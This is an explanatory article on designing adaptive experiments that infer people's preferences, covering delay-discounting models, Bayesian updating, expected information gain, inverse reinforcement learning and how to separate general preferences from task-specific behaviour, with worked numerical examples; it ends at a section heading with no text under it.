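# Designing experiments to infer what people want: adaptive design, hidden parameters and task-specific behaviour

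## Choices, models and hidden parameters

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they choose. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers all do this, largely with the same mathematics. A typical experiment begins by asking a person whether she would rather have $400 now or $800 in a year. If she takes the $400, she may be impatient or she may have answered carelessly, and the experimenter cannot tell which from a single answer. So the experimenter asks about other amounts and delays, and tries to pick questions whose answers will narrow down how she weighs money against time.

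### Impatience as a number

Psychologists use the term delay discounting for the way a reward loses value as the wait for it grows. The usual formula for it, which Mazur published in 1987, is a hyperbola:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount on offer, D is the delay in days, and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person today. Her discount rate, k, represents her impatience. The larger k is, the faster the reward's value falls with delay. At k = 0.001, the $800 in a year is worth $586 to her now, so she should wait. At k = 0.01, it is worth only $172, so she should take the $400. The two options are worth the same to her at k = 1/365, or about 0.0027.

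People's discount rates could plausibly fall almost anywhere in a very wide range. The 51 questions in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world* cover rates from roughly 0.0002 to 0.2 per day. A month's delay reduces a reward's value by less than 1% at the lowest rate and by about 86% at the highest.

The model uses a hyperbola because people's ranking of two rewards can change when both are delayed by the same number of days. Under exponential discounting, the ranking never changes, because a reward loses the same percentage of its value for every day of waiting, as a bank would calculate it. Suppose the impatient person with k = 0.01 has a year added to both dates, so she chooses between $400 in one year and $800 in two. The hyperbolic formula values the first at $86 and the second at $96, and she switches to the larger sum. *Comparing likelihood-based and likelihood-free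 approaches to fitting and comparing models* says that the hyperbolic model, unlike the exponential one, can produce these preference reversals.

### From values to choices

Nobody answers such questions with perfect consistency, least of all when the two options are nearly level. A second formula, the logistic rule, therefore turns the difference in value into a probability:

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_later − V_now)))

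The parameter β governs choice noise, the randomness with which a person departs from the option she values most according to the model. A higher β means less noise. At β = 0 she picks either option with equal probability, whatever the offer, and as β grows she picks the more valuable option almost every time. With β = 0.01, the patient person above waits for the $800 with a probability of 87%, and the impatient one with a probability of 9%. Because β is measured per dollar here, its value can't be carried over to a task with non-monetary rewards.

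The two formulas together make up a choice model, a formula or program that takes a question and a set of hidden parameters and gives the probability of each response. Here the hidden parameters are k and β. They are hidden because an experimenter cannot look them up and has to infer them from behaviour.

Other choice models follow the same two steps. In *Quantitative vs. Qualitative Outcomes*, Xu, Dan and colleagues (2024) studied risk tolerance by offering people a sure gain or a lottery. Their model multiplies the chance of winning by the prize raised to a power α, where a smaller α means more aversion to risk. It then passes the difference in value between the lottery and the sure gain through the same logistic rule. Machine learning also uses this rule, where it is called the Bradley–Terry model. The course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* use it for comparisons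 between two items, and it underlies direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one.

### Designs, priors and posteriors

A design is everything the experimenter sets in a trial or task. In the money example, that could be two amounts and two dates, though most experimenters hold some of these fixed. In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020) always offered a choice between $800 later and a smaller sum immediately, and varied only the smaller sum and the delay. Each design in their experiment is therefore a pair of numbers, such as ($400, 365 days).

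The prior is the probability that the experimenter assigns to each possible value of k before asking the first question. Experimenters usually use the same prior for all participants. *Knowing what to know* (2023) describes the ideal prior as one that matches the true distribution of the characteristic in the population the participants come from.

After she answers, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, a new probability distribution that takes her answer into account. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each value of k by the probability that the choice model gives to her answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The table shows this calculation for an experimenter who considers only two values of k, thinks them equally likely, and knows that β = 0.01.

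| | k = 0.001 | k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of taking $400 now over $800 in a year | 13% | 91% |
| Posterior after she takes the $400 | 13% | 87% |
| Probability of waiting when the sum on offer now is only $200 | 98% | 43% |
| Posterior after she waits | 25% | 75% |

The second answer moves the estimate slightly back towards patience. The shift is small because even the impatient person would wait for the $800 nearly half the time when the alternative is $200. In a real experiment, the same calculation runs over a range of values for k and β together. The width of the posterior, usually its standard deviation, measures how uncertain the experimenter still is.

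The choice of prior can distort the estimates. For their first 15 patients with substance use disorders, Ahn and colleagues capped k at 0.1, and some of the estimates reached the cap. No answer could have moved them past it, because a value with a prior probability of zero also has a posterior probability of zero. The team raised the cap to 1 for the remaining patients, and none of their estimates reached it.

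Ahn and colleagues found that an adaptive design needed few questions to give consistent results. It chose each question based on the answers so far, picking the one with the largest expected information gain, meaning the average reduction in uncertainty about the hidden parameters. They compared it with a staircase, a simple rule that moves the immediate sum up or down by ever smaller steps until the person is indifferent. Fifty-eight students did both procedures twice per visit, answering 42 questions each time. On the first visit, agreement between a student's two adaptive sessions passed 0.9 (where 1 is perfect) within seven questions, whereas the staircase had not reached 0.9 after all 42. The standard deviation of the posterior for the natural logarithm of k was 0.12 with the adaptive method and 0.41 with the staircase. The adaptive figure means an uncertainty of about 13% in k itself,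 which is very good for a psychological quantity. Across visits a month apart, agreement settled at around 0.8.

### From single choices to sequences

Much of what people do involves a series of connected choices rather than a single either-or choice. Someone walking across a field takes many small steps, and each makes sense only because of where it leads. The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations a person can be in), actions (what she can do in each), transitions (the probability that an action in one state leads to another) and a reward function, which assigns a value to each state or outcome and represents what she wants. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards by the same proportion at every step. This is exponential discounting, so it does not produce the reversals described above.

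*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) uses a six-by-six grid as an example. The states are the squares. The actions are moving in any of four directions or staying put, and the transitions are certain, so a move to the left always ends one square to the left. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and ends the walk, while an ordinary square gives a reward of −1. One corner is a jail that nobody can leave. Some squares hold mud, water or lava, and the person walking knows how much she dislikes each of them. The observer knows where these squares are but not what rewards she assigns to them, and begins with a uniform prior over rewards between −100 and 0.

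Suppose that the short way to the goal crosses two squares of mud, and that a detour replaces them with eight ordinary squares. She takes the detour. If she chose well, and ignoring the discount factor, two squares of mud must reduce her total reward by more than 8, so one must reduce it by more than 4. If she sometimes errs, the detour only makes such values more probable. The model of her errors extends the logistic rule to several actions. In each state she takes an action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. With only two actions, this reduces exactly to the rule for the money question, with Q in place of V. The probability of her whole walk in this grid is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

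Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds out how to act. The founding paper, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The grid version assumes only nearly optimal behaviour and adds a prior, which makes it the same calculation as the one for k. It combines a prior over reward functions with a choice model, which gives the probability of each walk under each reward function, to produce a posterior. A design is now a whole environment, or just the square on which the walk begins.

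Economists arrived at nearly the same model on their own and call it dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find the same formula for choice probabilities in both. They also describe the largest published application they know of, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance and scenery. Route recommendations based on these estimates improved by 16 to 24% on the developers' measure of route quality.

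Estimating a person's reward function is more useful than copying her actions when the surroundings change. If the mud in the grid moves, a record of which way she turned on each square is close to useless, but the observer can still use an estimate of how much she dislikes mud to predict where she will want to walk. Arora and Doshi make this argument for robots in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where even a small change in how reliably the machine moves can stop a copied set of actions from working but leave the reward function valid. The argument is good provided that the estimated reward function captures what the person wants, and not also incidental features of the setting in which she was observed.

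### Who is answering

Ahn and colleagues concede that no one knows a person's true discount rate, so their discounting experiment with students and patients could show that their estimates were consistent but not that they were correct.

A simulated participant is a program that produces responses in place of a person. The simplest kind generates its answers from the choice model. For example, a researcher can set k and β to 0.01, have the program draw each answer with the probability that the formulas give, and check whether the estimation procedure returns 0.01 from those answers. Bajgar and colleagues tested their method this way, using programs that walked the grid according to known rewards, so they could check the estimates against the truth. However, such a participant obeys the choice model by construction, and a person may not. Researchers can also ask a language model to answer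 as a person would, but then the choice model is no longer guaranteed to be correct, and there are no known parameter values to check the estimates against.

### A precise estimate of the wrong thing

After asking the woman with the $400 twenty well-chosen questions, the experimenter has a narrow posterior for her k and would like to use it to predict other choices. For example, the experimenter may want to know whether she will take a small helping of her favourite food today or a larger one next month, or whether she will put up with a tiresome treatment now for better health in five years. The formula accepts any amount and any delay, so it is mathematically possible to predict these choices using the k from the money questions.

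The predictions would often be poor. Odum, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Delay discounting of different outcomes*, collected 86 correlations from 38 studies that had measured how steeply the same people discount money and something else, such as food, alcohol or health. Nearly all were positive, and the mean was 0.35, which implies that people's discounting of money accounts for about 12% of the variance in their discounting of the other outcome. For health in particular, the review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* cites correlations with money from 0.06 to 0.28. Measurement noise explains some of the weakness of these correlations, but probably not most of it. If both measures had a test-retest reliability of 0.8, the usual correction for noise would raise 0.35 only to about 0.44.

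Odum and colleagues also found that people discount almost everything else more steeply than money. An experimenter could allow for that by raising everyone's k by the same factor when predicting choices about food. A common factor can't correct for the weak correlation, because the error differs from person to person. Asking more questions about money would make the posterior for k even narrower, but it wouldn't show how much of a person's k is a general preference that holds across tasks and how much is specific to questions about money.

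A system that acts on someone's behalf, such as by driving her car or arranging her medical care, will eventually face a kind of situation in which it has never observed her choices. It can then rely only on the part of its estimate of what she wants that carries over to the new situation, and a narrow posterior is not evidence that much of the estimate does.

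## How to choose the most informative experiment

Experimenters with time for only a few questions have to compare the options before hearing any answers. They usually do this by computing how much they can expect to learn from each question. Lindley (1956) introduced this measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, deriving it from Claude Shannon's information theory. He intended it for experiments run to gain knowledge rather than those that must end in a decision.

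### Uncertainty in bits

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a matter with two possible outcomes, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of an experiment's outcome, when there are two possible outcomes, is 1 bit if they are equally probable, 0.61 bits if their probabilities are 85% and 15%, and 0 if one is certain.

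The information gained from an answer is the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs before it minus their entropy afterwards. A single answer can leave the experimenter less certain. In the example with the $400, the woman's second answer raised the entropy from 0.56 to 0.82 bits, because it brought the two values of k closer to being equally probable. But the average over all the answers a person might give, each weighted by its probability, is never negative. That average is the expected information gain:

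EIG(d) = E[ log₂( p(θ | y, d) / p(θ) ) ]

Here d is the design, θ the hidden parameters and y the response. E is an average over values of θ drawn from the prior and over the responses that the choice model gives for each value. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial for behavioural scientists, uses this formula, which is also called mutual information.

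Bayes' rule turns the formula into one that is often easier to compute. The rule implies that p(θ | y, d) / p(θ) equals p(y | θ, d) / p(y | d), so the logarithm splits into a part about the response when θ is known and a part about the response when it is not. Averaging both gives

EIG(d) = H(y | d) − E[ H(y | θ, d) ]

The expected information gain is the entropy of the predicted response minus the average entropy that would remain if the experimenter knew θ, which is choice noise. A good question is therefore one whose answer the experimenter cannot predict now but could predict fairly well if they knew the person's parameters. This form is practical because it only requires computing entropy over responses, which usually have two or three possible values, however many parameters the model has. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, which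 applies the method to perception experiments, uses this form because it suits calculations based on random samples.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter has narrowed a woman's discount rate to two equally likely values, k = 0.01 and k = 0.05 per day. The later option is always £100 in 30 days, and β is 0.1 per pound. The hyperbolic formula implies that the £100 is worth about £77 to her today if k = 0.01 and £40 if k = 0.05. The experimenter only has to choose how much to offer her now.

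| Offer now | P(wait) if k = 0.01 | P(wait) if k = 0.05 | Entropy of predicted response | Average entropy once k is known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 99.7% | 88% | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.05 bits |
| £40 | 98% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.25 bits |
| £60 | 84% | 12% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 bits |
| £90 | 21% | 0.7% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 bits |

The experimenter would learn almost nothing from an offer of £20, because she will probably wait whichever value of k is right. At £40 the experimenter is quite uncertain what she will do, but much of that uncertainty comes from noise in her choices. If k is 0.05, the two options are worth the same to her and she is equally likely to choose either. The £60 offer falls between the two valuations, so she will probably take it if k is 0.05 and wait if k is the other value. The best offer in whole pounds is £58, about halfway between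 the valuations, but it beats £60 by less than 0.01 bits, where the most any question with two possible answers can yield is 1 bit.

If the experimenter can also vary the delay, the best design is roughly a choice between £50 now and £100 in 45 days, which yields 0.45 bits of information. At that delay, the two discount rates differ most in the value they give the £100.

Calculating the expected gain from the change in beliefs gives the same 0.42 bits for the £60 offer. If she takes the £60, the probability of k = 0.05 rises to 85% and the experimenter gains 0.39 bits. If she waits, the probability of k = 0.01 rises to 88% and the experimenter gains 0.46 bits. There is a 52% chance that she takes the money and a 48% chance that she waits, so the weighted average of the gains is 0.42 bits.

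If she takes the £60, the experimenter repeats the calculation with a prior of 15% on k = 0.01 and 85% on k = 0.05. The best offer rises to about £62, and its expected information gain is only 0.24 bits, partly because there is less uncertainty left to remove. The offer rises because an impatient person will seldom turn down £62 by mistake, so waiting would be stronger evidence against k = 0.05, the value the experimenter now favours. If she takes the £62, the probability of k = 0.05 rises to 97%. If she waits, the two values become nearly equally likely again, with 59% on k = 0.01.

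Optimizing an experiment doesn't always help much. With a β of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the best offer in this example yields about 0.006 bits, because her answers are almost random whatever the experimenter asks. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* calls this a floor effect. It also describes a ceiling, where a design worked out by hand for a simple problem may already be so good that a computer can barely improve it.

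With a realistic number of possible values for k and β, the averages become integrals that a computer has to approximate while the participant waits for the next question. Daviet's *Sequential Optimal Inference for Experiments with Bayesian Particle Filters* approximates them using a large set of random draws from the current posterior, called particles, each of which is a complete guess at the person's parameters. For every candidate question, the program computes the probability of each answer under each particle, averages these into an overall prediction, and takes the difference in entropies as in the table. It then asks the question with the largest difference and updates the particles to reflect the answer.

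### Choosing in advance or as the answers come in

A static design fixes every question before the session starts. The experimenter still maximises expected information gain, but does so for the whole set of questions at once, averaging over participants drawn from the prior.

Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, computed designs ahead of time for a two-player game. The first player learns which of two states the world is in, then either stops, which pays both players a fixed amount, or goes on. If the first player goes on, the second player must choose left or right without knowing the state. The researchers could set the largest payout and the probability of each state, and they searched a grid of 400 candidate designs for the pair of settings that would best distinguish three theories of how people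 play the game. Five pairs of players over three rounds can produce about 35 trillion different datasets, so the researchers simulated the likely ones rather than going through them all. Settings proposed by experts in economics and behavioural economics were more expensive and less informative than the computed design, which suggests that intuition is a poor guide even with only two numbers to set.

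An adaptive design recomputes the scores after every answer. This can be more efficient because a question that is informative for the average participant may reveal little about the current one. For example, once the experimenter is sure that someone is impatient, questions that separate patient people from very patient ones are no longer useful.

But adaptive designs have drawbacks too. The software has to update the experiment almost in real time, and Valentin and colleagues point out that participants may notice that their answers affect the questions and change their behaviour. Daviet lists deliberate manipulation as an open problem. In the worked example, taking the £60 leads to a next offer of about £62, whereas waiting leads to one of about £54. If the experimenter pays out one of the participant's choices at random, a participant who spots the pattern can profit by acting more impatient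 than she is.

Adaptive methods also differ in how far ahead they plan. Most use one-step-ahead, or greedy, selection, which chooses the question with the highest expected information gain from the next answer alone. This misses questions that are useful only in combination. For example, if the experimenter thinks there is a 50% chance that a participant has mixed up the two response buttons, the £60 question gives no information about k, because patient and impatient people are equally likely to press "wait". Asking whether she prefers £100 today or £1 today would expose the mix-up, but also gives no information about k. A greedy method that scores questions only by their information about k would therefore give each a score of zero, even though asking both would yield 0.42 bits.

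To find such combinations, the experimenter has to plan over the whole session, and the number of cases grows very fast. The 42 two-way choices in Ahn and colleagues' discounting sessions allow more than four trillion different sequences of answers. Deep adaptive design, which Foster and colleagues published in 2021, avoids searching through them during the session by doing the slow computation beforehand. It uses simulated sessions to train a neural network as a policy, a rule that chooses the next question from the questions and answers so far. The training rewards the information gained by the end of the session, so the network can learn to choose a question that becomes useful only later. The network is trained by gradients, which means making many small improvements, and this works less easily when the experimenter has to pick from a fixed list of questions than when the questions vary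 continuously.

It is hard to say in general how much planning improves on greedy selection. When the person's answers depend on one or two parameters and every question gives direct information about them, as in the discounting example, greedy selection probably does almost as well.

### Adaptive methods for psychology and economics

Adaptive design optimization (ADO), the best-known adaptive method in cognitive science, follows the greedy cycle above. Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues presented it in 2010 in *Adaptive Design Optimization*. It was originally designed to tell rival models apart, so θ in the formula was the identity of the correct model rather than a parameter such as k. In *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung used it to decide whether a power, exponential or hyperbolic curve best describes how memory fades with time. The discounting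 experiment by Ahn and colleagues used the same method to estimate k and β.

Economists have developed their own versions for measuring preferences. Toubia and three co-authors published DEEP (Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences) in 2013 to estimate how people treat delay and risk. DOSE (dynamically optimized sequential experimentation) goes back to a 2010 paper by Wang, Filiba and Camerer. DOSE's scoring rule, as given by Balietti and colleagues, differs slightly from Lindley's. For each hypothesis about the person, it measures how far the predicted answers diverge from those of all the other hypotheses combined, then averages the results. This rule ranks the four offers in the table in the same order as expected information gain does.

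In 2019, Imai and Camerer applied DOSE to questions in which a person divides a budget between an earlier and a later date instead of choosing one or the other. Such a question has many possible answers, so a single response can in principle provide more than 1 bit of information.

*Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) presents a general system for running adaptive experiments online. The researcher describes the choice model in Pyro, a programming library that carries out the Bayesian calculations automatically. PsyNet, a platform for online experiments, delivers the questions and collects the answers. The system takes its scoring rule from active inference, a theory of how living things perceive and act. The rule adds a term, U(d), to expected information gain to represent how desirable the outcome of a question is. A researcher can use it, for example, to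 penalise questions that take people too long. If the researcher has no preference among outcomes, U(d) has no effect and the rule is the same as in ADO.

One test of the method measured how much people know about a topic, using 15 trivia questions. The probability of a correct answer follows the logistic rule, with the person's ability minus the question's difficulty in place of the difference in value. Neither the abilities nor the difficulties were known at the start, so the program estimated both as it went along. It stopped questioning a person when the best remaining question was expected to yield less than 0.04 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms), or about 0.06 bits. The £20 offer in the table would fall just short of that threshold.

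The 200 participants in the live experiment answered 9.9 questions on average instead of 15, in line with the 30 to 40% reduction that Gautheron and colleagues report. To measure how much accuracy the shorter test lost, they replayed the procedure on data from earlier participants who had answered all 15 questions. With an average of 9.6 questions, the short test kept 96% of the information that the full test gave about ability. The same number of questions chosen at random gave less, so some of the benefit came from how the questions were selected. The ability estimates from the short and full tests also agreed very closely, with an R² of 0.96, but this figure is inflated because the short test used a subset of the same answers.

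The saving varied between participants. The first ones answered nearly all the questions, because the program was still learning how difficult the questions were. Gautheron and colleagues warn that later participants probably get more accurate results, which would be unfair in a test with consequences for the people taking it. A similar saving is plausible for preferences, but the experiment did not test this, because it measured knowledge, where each question has a correct answer.

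The second term mattered in their other experiment, which aimed to find the trivia questions that best distinguish people with a college education from people without one. Each participant answered five questions. In simulations on recorded answers, the system identified the best question up to about three times as often as a design that spread the questions evenly.

### When the likelihood is out of reach

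All of this requires the likelihood, which is the probability that the choice model gives to a particular set of responses. For the logistic rule, calculating it takes one line of arithmetic. More realistic models are often programs that simulate a person step by step, with internal states that the experimenter never sees, such as whether the person is exploring or sticking with what they know. Such a program is easy to run, but calculating the probability of a particular sequence of choices can be impossible in practice, because many different sequences of internal states could have led to it.

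Valentin and colleagues get round this with a neural network that learns from simulated data alone, by a method that Kleinegesse and Gutmann published in 2020. The network takes a set of parameters θ and a set of responses y and returns a single number, T(θ, y), which should be high if the two belong together. Training maximises

E_matched[ T(θ, y) ] − E_mismatched[ exp( T(θ, y) − 1 ) ]

A matched pair contains parameters and the responses the program produced with them, while a mismatched pair combines responses from one run with parameters drawn independently from the prior. To distinguish the two, the network has to learn which responses are typical of which parameters. If the responses carry no information about the parameters, it can't distinguish them.

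This quantity is a lower bound on the true expected information gain for any function T the network computes. Training raises the bound towards the true value, and the two are equal when T(θ, y) = 1 + ln( p(θ | y, d) / p(θ) ).

For the £60 question, a network that has learned nothing and returns 1 for every pair gives a bound of 1 − 1 = 0. A perfect network returns 1.53 for the pair "k = 0.05, takes the £60", because taking the £60 raises the probability of k = 0.05 from 50% to 85%. It returns −0.20 for "k = 0.01, takes the £60". With the correct values for the two pairs in which she waits, the bound is 0.29 nats, or 0.42 bits, as before.

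The trained network also gives the posterior almost for free. Rearranging the condition for a perfect network gives

p(θ | y, d) = p(θ) exp( T(θ, y) − 1 )

If the woman takes the £60, the posterior probability of k = 0.05 is 0.5 × exp(0.53), or 85%, as before. The experimenter can therefore feed a real participant's responses into the network and get a posterior immediately, without computing a likelihood. Networks vary a good deal with their random starting points, so Valentin and colleagues trained 50 and averaged their posteriors.

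Finding the best design takes a further search, because each candidate needs its own simulations and training. Valentin and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a smooth surface to the scores of the designs tried so far and uses it to pick the next design that might score better. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Simulator Models of Cognition*, had already tried the approach on simulated data.

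The design with the highest lower bound may not be the most informative one if the network comes closer to the true value for some designs than for others. The bound guarantees only that the chosen design is at least as informative, under the model, as its score. This guarantee is only approximate when the program estimates the averages from a limited number of simulations.

### From a question to a finished experiment

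The 2023 tutorial describes the process in six steps. Its running example is a bandit task, in which a person repeatedly chooses among three options that pay off with different, unknown probabilities. The comparison of estimates across tasks covers how the designs performed with real participants.

1. Decide what the experiment is for. The usual aims are to find out which of several models describes a person best and to estimate the parameters of one model.
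2. Write each theory as a program that produces responses, and choose a prior for its parameters. A vague prior can lead the procedure to spend questions on things that researchers already know.
3. Decide which parts of the experiment to optimise. In the bandit task these are the payoff probabilities of the three options, while the number of choices stays at 30 per block to avoid tiring people. The researcher can also rule out designs that seem too artificial.
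4. Train the networks on simulated data and search for the design with the highest bound.
5. Try the design on simulated participants and check whether the analysis recovers their parameters. If it fails, or if the programs behave implausibly under the chosen design, go back and revise the models before recruiting anyone.
6. Run the experiment and use the trained networks to compute the posteriors.

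Steps 1, 2 and 5 would improve an experiment even if the researcher picked the questions by hand. Their main benefit here is making the researcher state the assumptions that the computer will apply exactly as written.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Expected information gain is an average over the responses that the choice model predicts, so its accuracy depends on the model's. In the worked example, β is fixed at 0.1 per pound. If the later sum is raised to £1,000 and the best offer to about £585, the formula gives an expected gain of almost the full 1 bit from a single question, because the model predicts almost no mistakes when the options differ so much in value. But people still misread questions and press the wrong button when the stakes are ten times higher.

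The calculation also needs a sound prior. If the woman's true k is 0.025, which the experimenter has ruled out, she will take the £60 57% of the time. After asking the question twenty times, the experimenter has about a two-in-three chance of being more than 99% certain of one wrong value, either 0.01 or 0.05. An adaptive method bases its later questions on beliefs like these, so an error in the model or the prior affects which data are collected as well as how they are interpreted.

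Even with a correct model and prior, the score measures only information about the parameters the experimenter chose as the target. The £60 question gives 0.42 bits about how this woman discounts money. We can't calculate how much information it gives about her patience in general from a model that uses a single k for both.

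## What makes a preference general and a quirk task-specific

Someone who waits patiently for money in an experiment may be patient in general or only patient with money. To keep these possibilities apart, an experimenter can write a person's estimated parameter as a sum of three parts:

x = g + s + e

Here x is the estimate from one task, g is the part the person brings to every task, s is the part specific to her behaviour in this task, and e is measurement error. For discount rates, the best x to use is the natural logarithm of k minus the average for that task. Subtracting the average removes anything everyone shares, such as the steeper discounting of food that Odum and colleagues found. When she repeats the task, s recurs, whereas e, which comes from careless answers and too few questions, changes each time.

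Suppose the woman's x for money is −1, so her discount rate is about 37% of the average person's. She may be patient in general (g = −1, s = 0), average in general but unusually patient with money (g = 0, s = −1), or very patient in general but less so with money (g = −3, s = 2). More questions about money would shrink e but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. If her x for food is +1, she seems less likely to be very patient in general, but the experimenter now has to infer three unknowns, g and a separate s for each task, from two numbers.

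The usual solution is to assume that a person's task-specific term s averages zero over some family of tasks, which makes the general term g her average over that family. A preference is therefore general only across the stated family of tasks. If the family contains only questions about money, g includes everything peculiar to how she treats money. If it also contains food, health and physical effort, those peculiarities become part of s.

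### Five sources of task-specific behaviour

What people do in a task depends partly on the task's goal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) models a person's reward as the sum of a known reward for the task and an unknown reward that she carries from task to task. In the paper's example, fetching coffee and driving to work have different goals, but the person cares about her health, her finances and the law in both. An observer who overlooked the task's reward would conclude from watching her park that she likes parking for its own sake. Conversely, a self-driving car given only the task's reward might park perfectly but box in the neighbouring cars.

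A person may also adopt a strategy that suits the statistics of the task. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, give the example of a shopper who keeps buying from one supplier because looking for a better price takes effort. If a search costs C, the item costs p just after a search, and the price she pays creeps up by a fraction δ with each purchase, the cheapest policy is to search once every r purchases, where

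r = √(2C / δp)

With C = £2, p = £4 and δ = 1%, she should buy ten times before looking around again. If prices rise by 4% instead, she should look around after five. This halves r without any change in what she wants, though an observer might take r for a measure of loyalty. Valentin and colleagues note that participants in the same task may differ in their strategies or their priorities, and that a model's parameters can represent either.

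Habits and response biases are patterns of choice that don't depend on what the options are worth. Someone may favour the left-hand button, or keep choosing an option because she chose it before.

Some preferences depend on context. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. The researchers separately varied the time of day when workers chose and the time of day when the snack was delivered. Wanting a chocolate bar for the late afternoon and an apple for just after lunch would be a sensible context-dependent preference, because people are hungrier later in the day. But workers were also more likely to pick unhealthy snacks when they chose in the late afternoon, even when the delivery time was the same. That effect doesn't qualify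 as such a preference, because their hunger while choosing had no bearing on how hungry they would be when the snack came.

The last source is an error in the choice model, which can make a person's k appear to differ between tasks when it is the same. Suppose a sum of A pounds is worth √A to her, because each extra pound matters less than the one before, and her true k is 0.01. She is then indifferent between £59 now and £100 in 30 days. The usual formula assumes that value is proportional to the amount, so it converts this answer into a k of 0.023. If the value of food to her is proportional to the amount, the formula gives the correct 0.01 for food, and she appears more than twice as impatient with money as with food.

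An experimenter can tell these sources apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Source | What to change | What would point to this source |
|---|---|---|
| The task's goal | What the task pays for, or the instructions | Her behaviour follows the new goal, and what remains after subtracting the task's payoff matches other tasks |
| A strategy | How often things happen in the task, with time to learn the new pattern | She shifts towards whatever now works better |
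| A habit or response bias | Details that don't affect the outcome, such as the side of the screen | Her responses follow the detail, or persist after they stop paying |
| A preference that depends on context | The feature of the context that she gives as her reason | Her choices change with that feature, in repeated sessions and with real stakes |
| An error in the model | The questions within the task, or the formula | The estimate drifts with the questions, and a better formula removes the difference |

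In the square-root example, the same woman would get a k of nearly 0.06 from questions about a one-year delay. No single discount rate could explain this drift in k.

Strategies and habits are the hardest to separate. Stigler and Becker regard habit as a way to save the effort of gathering information and making decisions, so it often makes sense to carry on as before through a temporary change. On their account, older people adapt less than younger people to a permanent change because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ways. An experimenter who alters the payoffs for ten minutes therefore can't tell a stubborn habit from a reasonable decision not to relearn the task. The change has to last long enough and matter enough to make adapting worthwhile.

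### Four cases

A person might be patient with money but impatient with food. She can save money or spend it on food later, but a meal satisfies her hunger only when she eats it. The experimenter could ask her the food questions before and after lunch. If her impatience disappears after lunch, it came from her hunger while answering, as with the snacks. If it persists over several sessions, even after accounting for the falling value of extra helpings, then she has different preferences about waiting for food and waiting for money. A system that plans her meals should respect her impatience with food rather than correct it towards her patience with money.

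Suppose a participant has two buttons, one that always pays £1 and one that always pays 90p. She knows this but still presses the worse one now and then, because she is bored and variety costs her only 10p. A standard choice model has no term for boredom, so it would wrongly attribute these presses to choice noise or, if it has a parameter for exploration, to curiosity about the options. Boredom and the model's logistic rule both predict fewer such presses when the gap in pay is larger, so widening the gap would not prove that she is bored. Timing is a better clue, since boredom should make her switch more as the session goes on. Her boredom may reflect a general taste for variety, which could also affect which restaurants she picks, or it may be a quirk of this task, a weariness with a dull experiment that would end when the experiment does. Only her behaviour elsewhere could settle which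 it is.

A driver who is reckless only in a simulator may have the same preferences there as on the road. She wants to avoid hurting herself or anyone else, and nothing she does in the simulator can hurt anyone, so even a perfect record of her simulated driving would contain no information about that preference. If she slows down once each crash reduces her payment, that would support this explanation, though it would measure how much she dislikes losing money, not how much she dislikes injury. She might instead be misjudging her speed because the simulator doesn't move. The experimenter can check this by covering the speedometer and asking her to drive at 50 km/h. If she drives much faster, a model that assumes she knows her speed is wrong.

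Stigler and Becker's account of fashion suggests that the shopper who buys differently when watched has a constant desire for social distinction, and that an audience changes how much of it a purchase brings. This description is simpler than one in which she has two sets of preferences. They point out that fashion is confined to things other people see, which excludes car parts such as pistons. By the same reasoning, being watched should change which coat she buys but not which drain cleaner. If she switches to worthier brands of everything, she may be trying to please the experimenter, a goal the study itself introduced. The experimenter can't observe her unwatched directly, but could compare the session with her past receipts. In either case, the model should include the audience because it is part of the design.

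### The argument for seeking general preferences

Researchers who want to infer general preferences rely on an argument that they seldom set out in full:

1. People have preferences that stay fixed across settings.
2. Their behaviour mixes these preferences with features of the setting.
3. Observations from a few settings cannot separate the two.
4. Acting well on someone's behalf in a new setting requires the fixed part.

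If all four premises hold, anyone building a system to act for people in unfamiliar situations should observe those people in many settings, chosen to isolate what stays the same across them. Each premise has serious critics.

### Stable or constructed preferences

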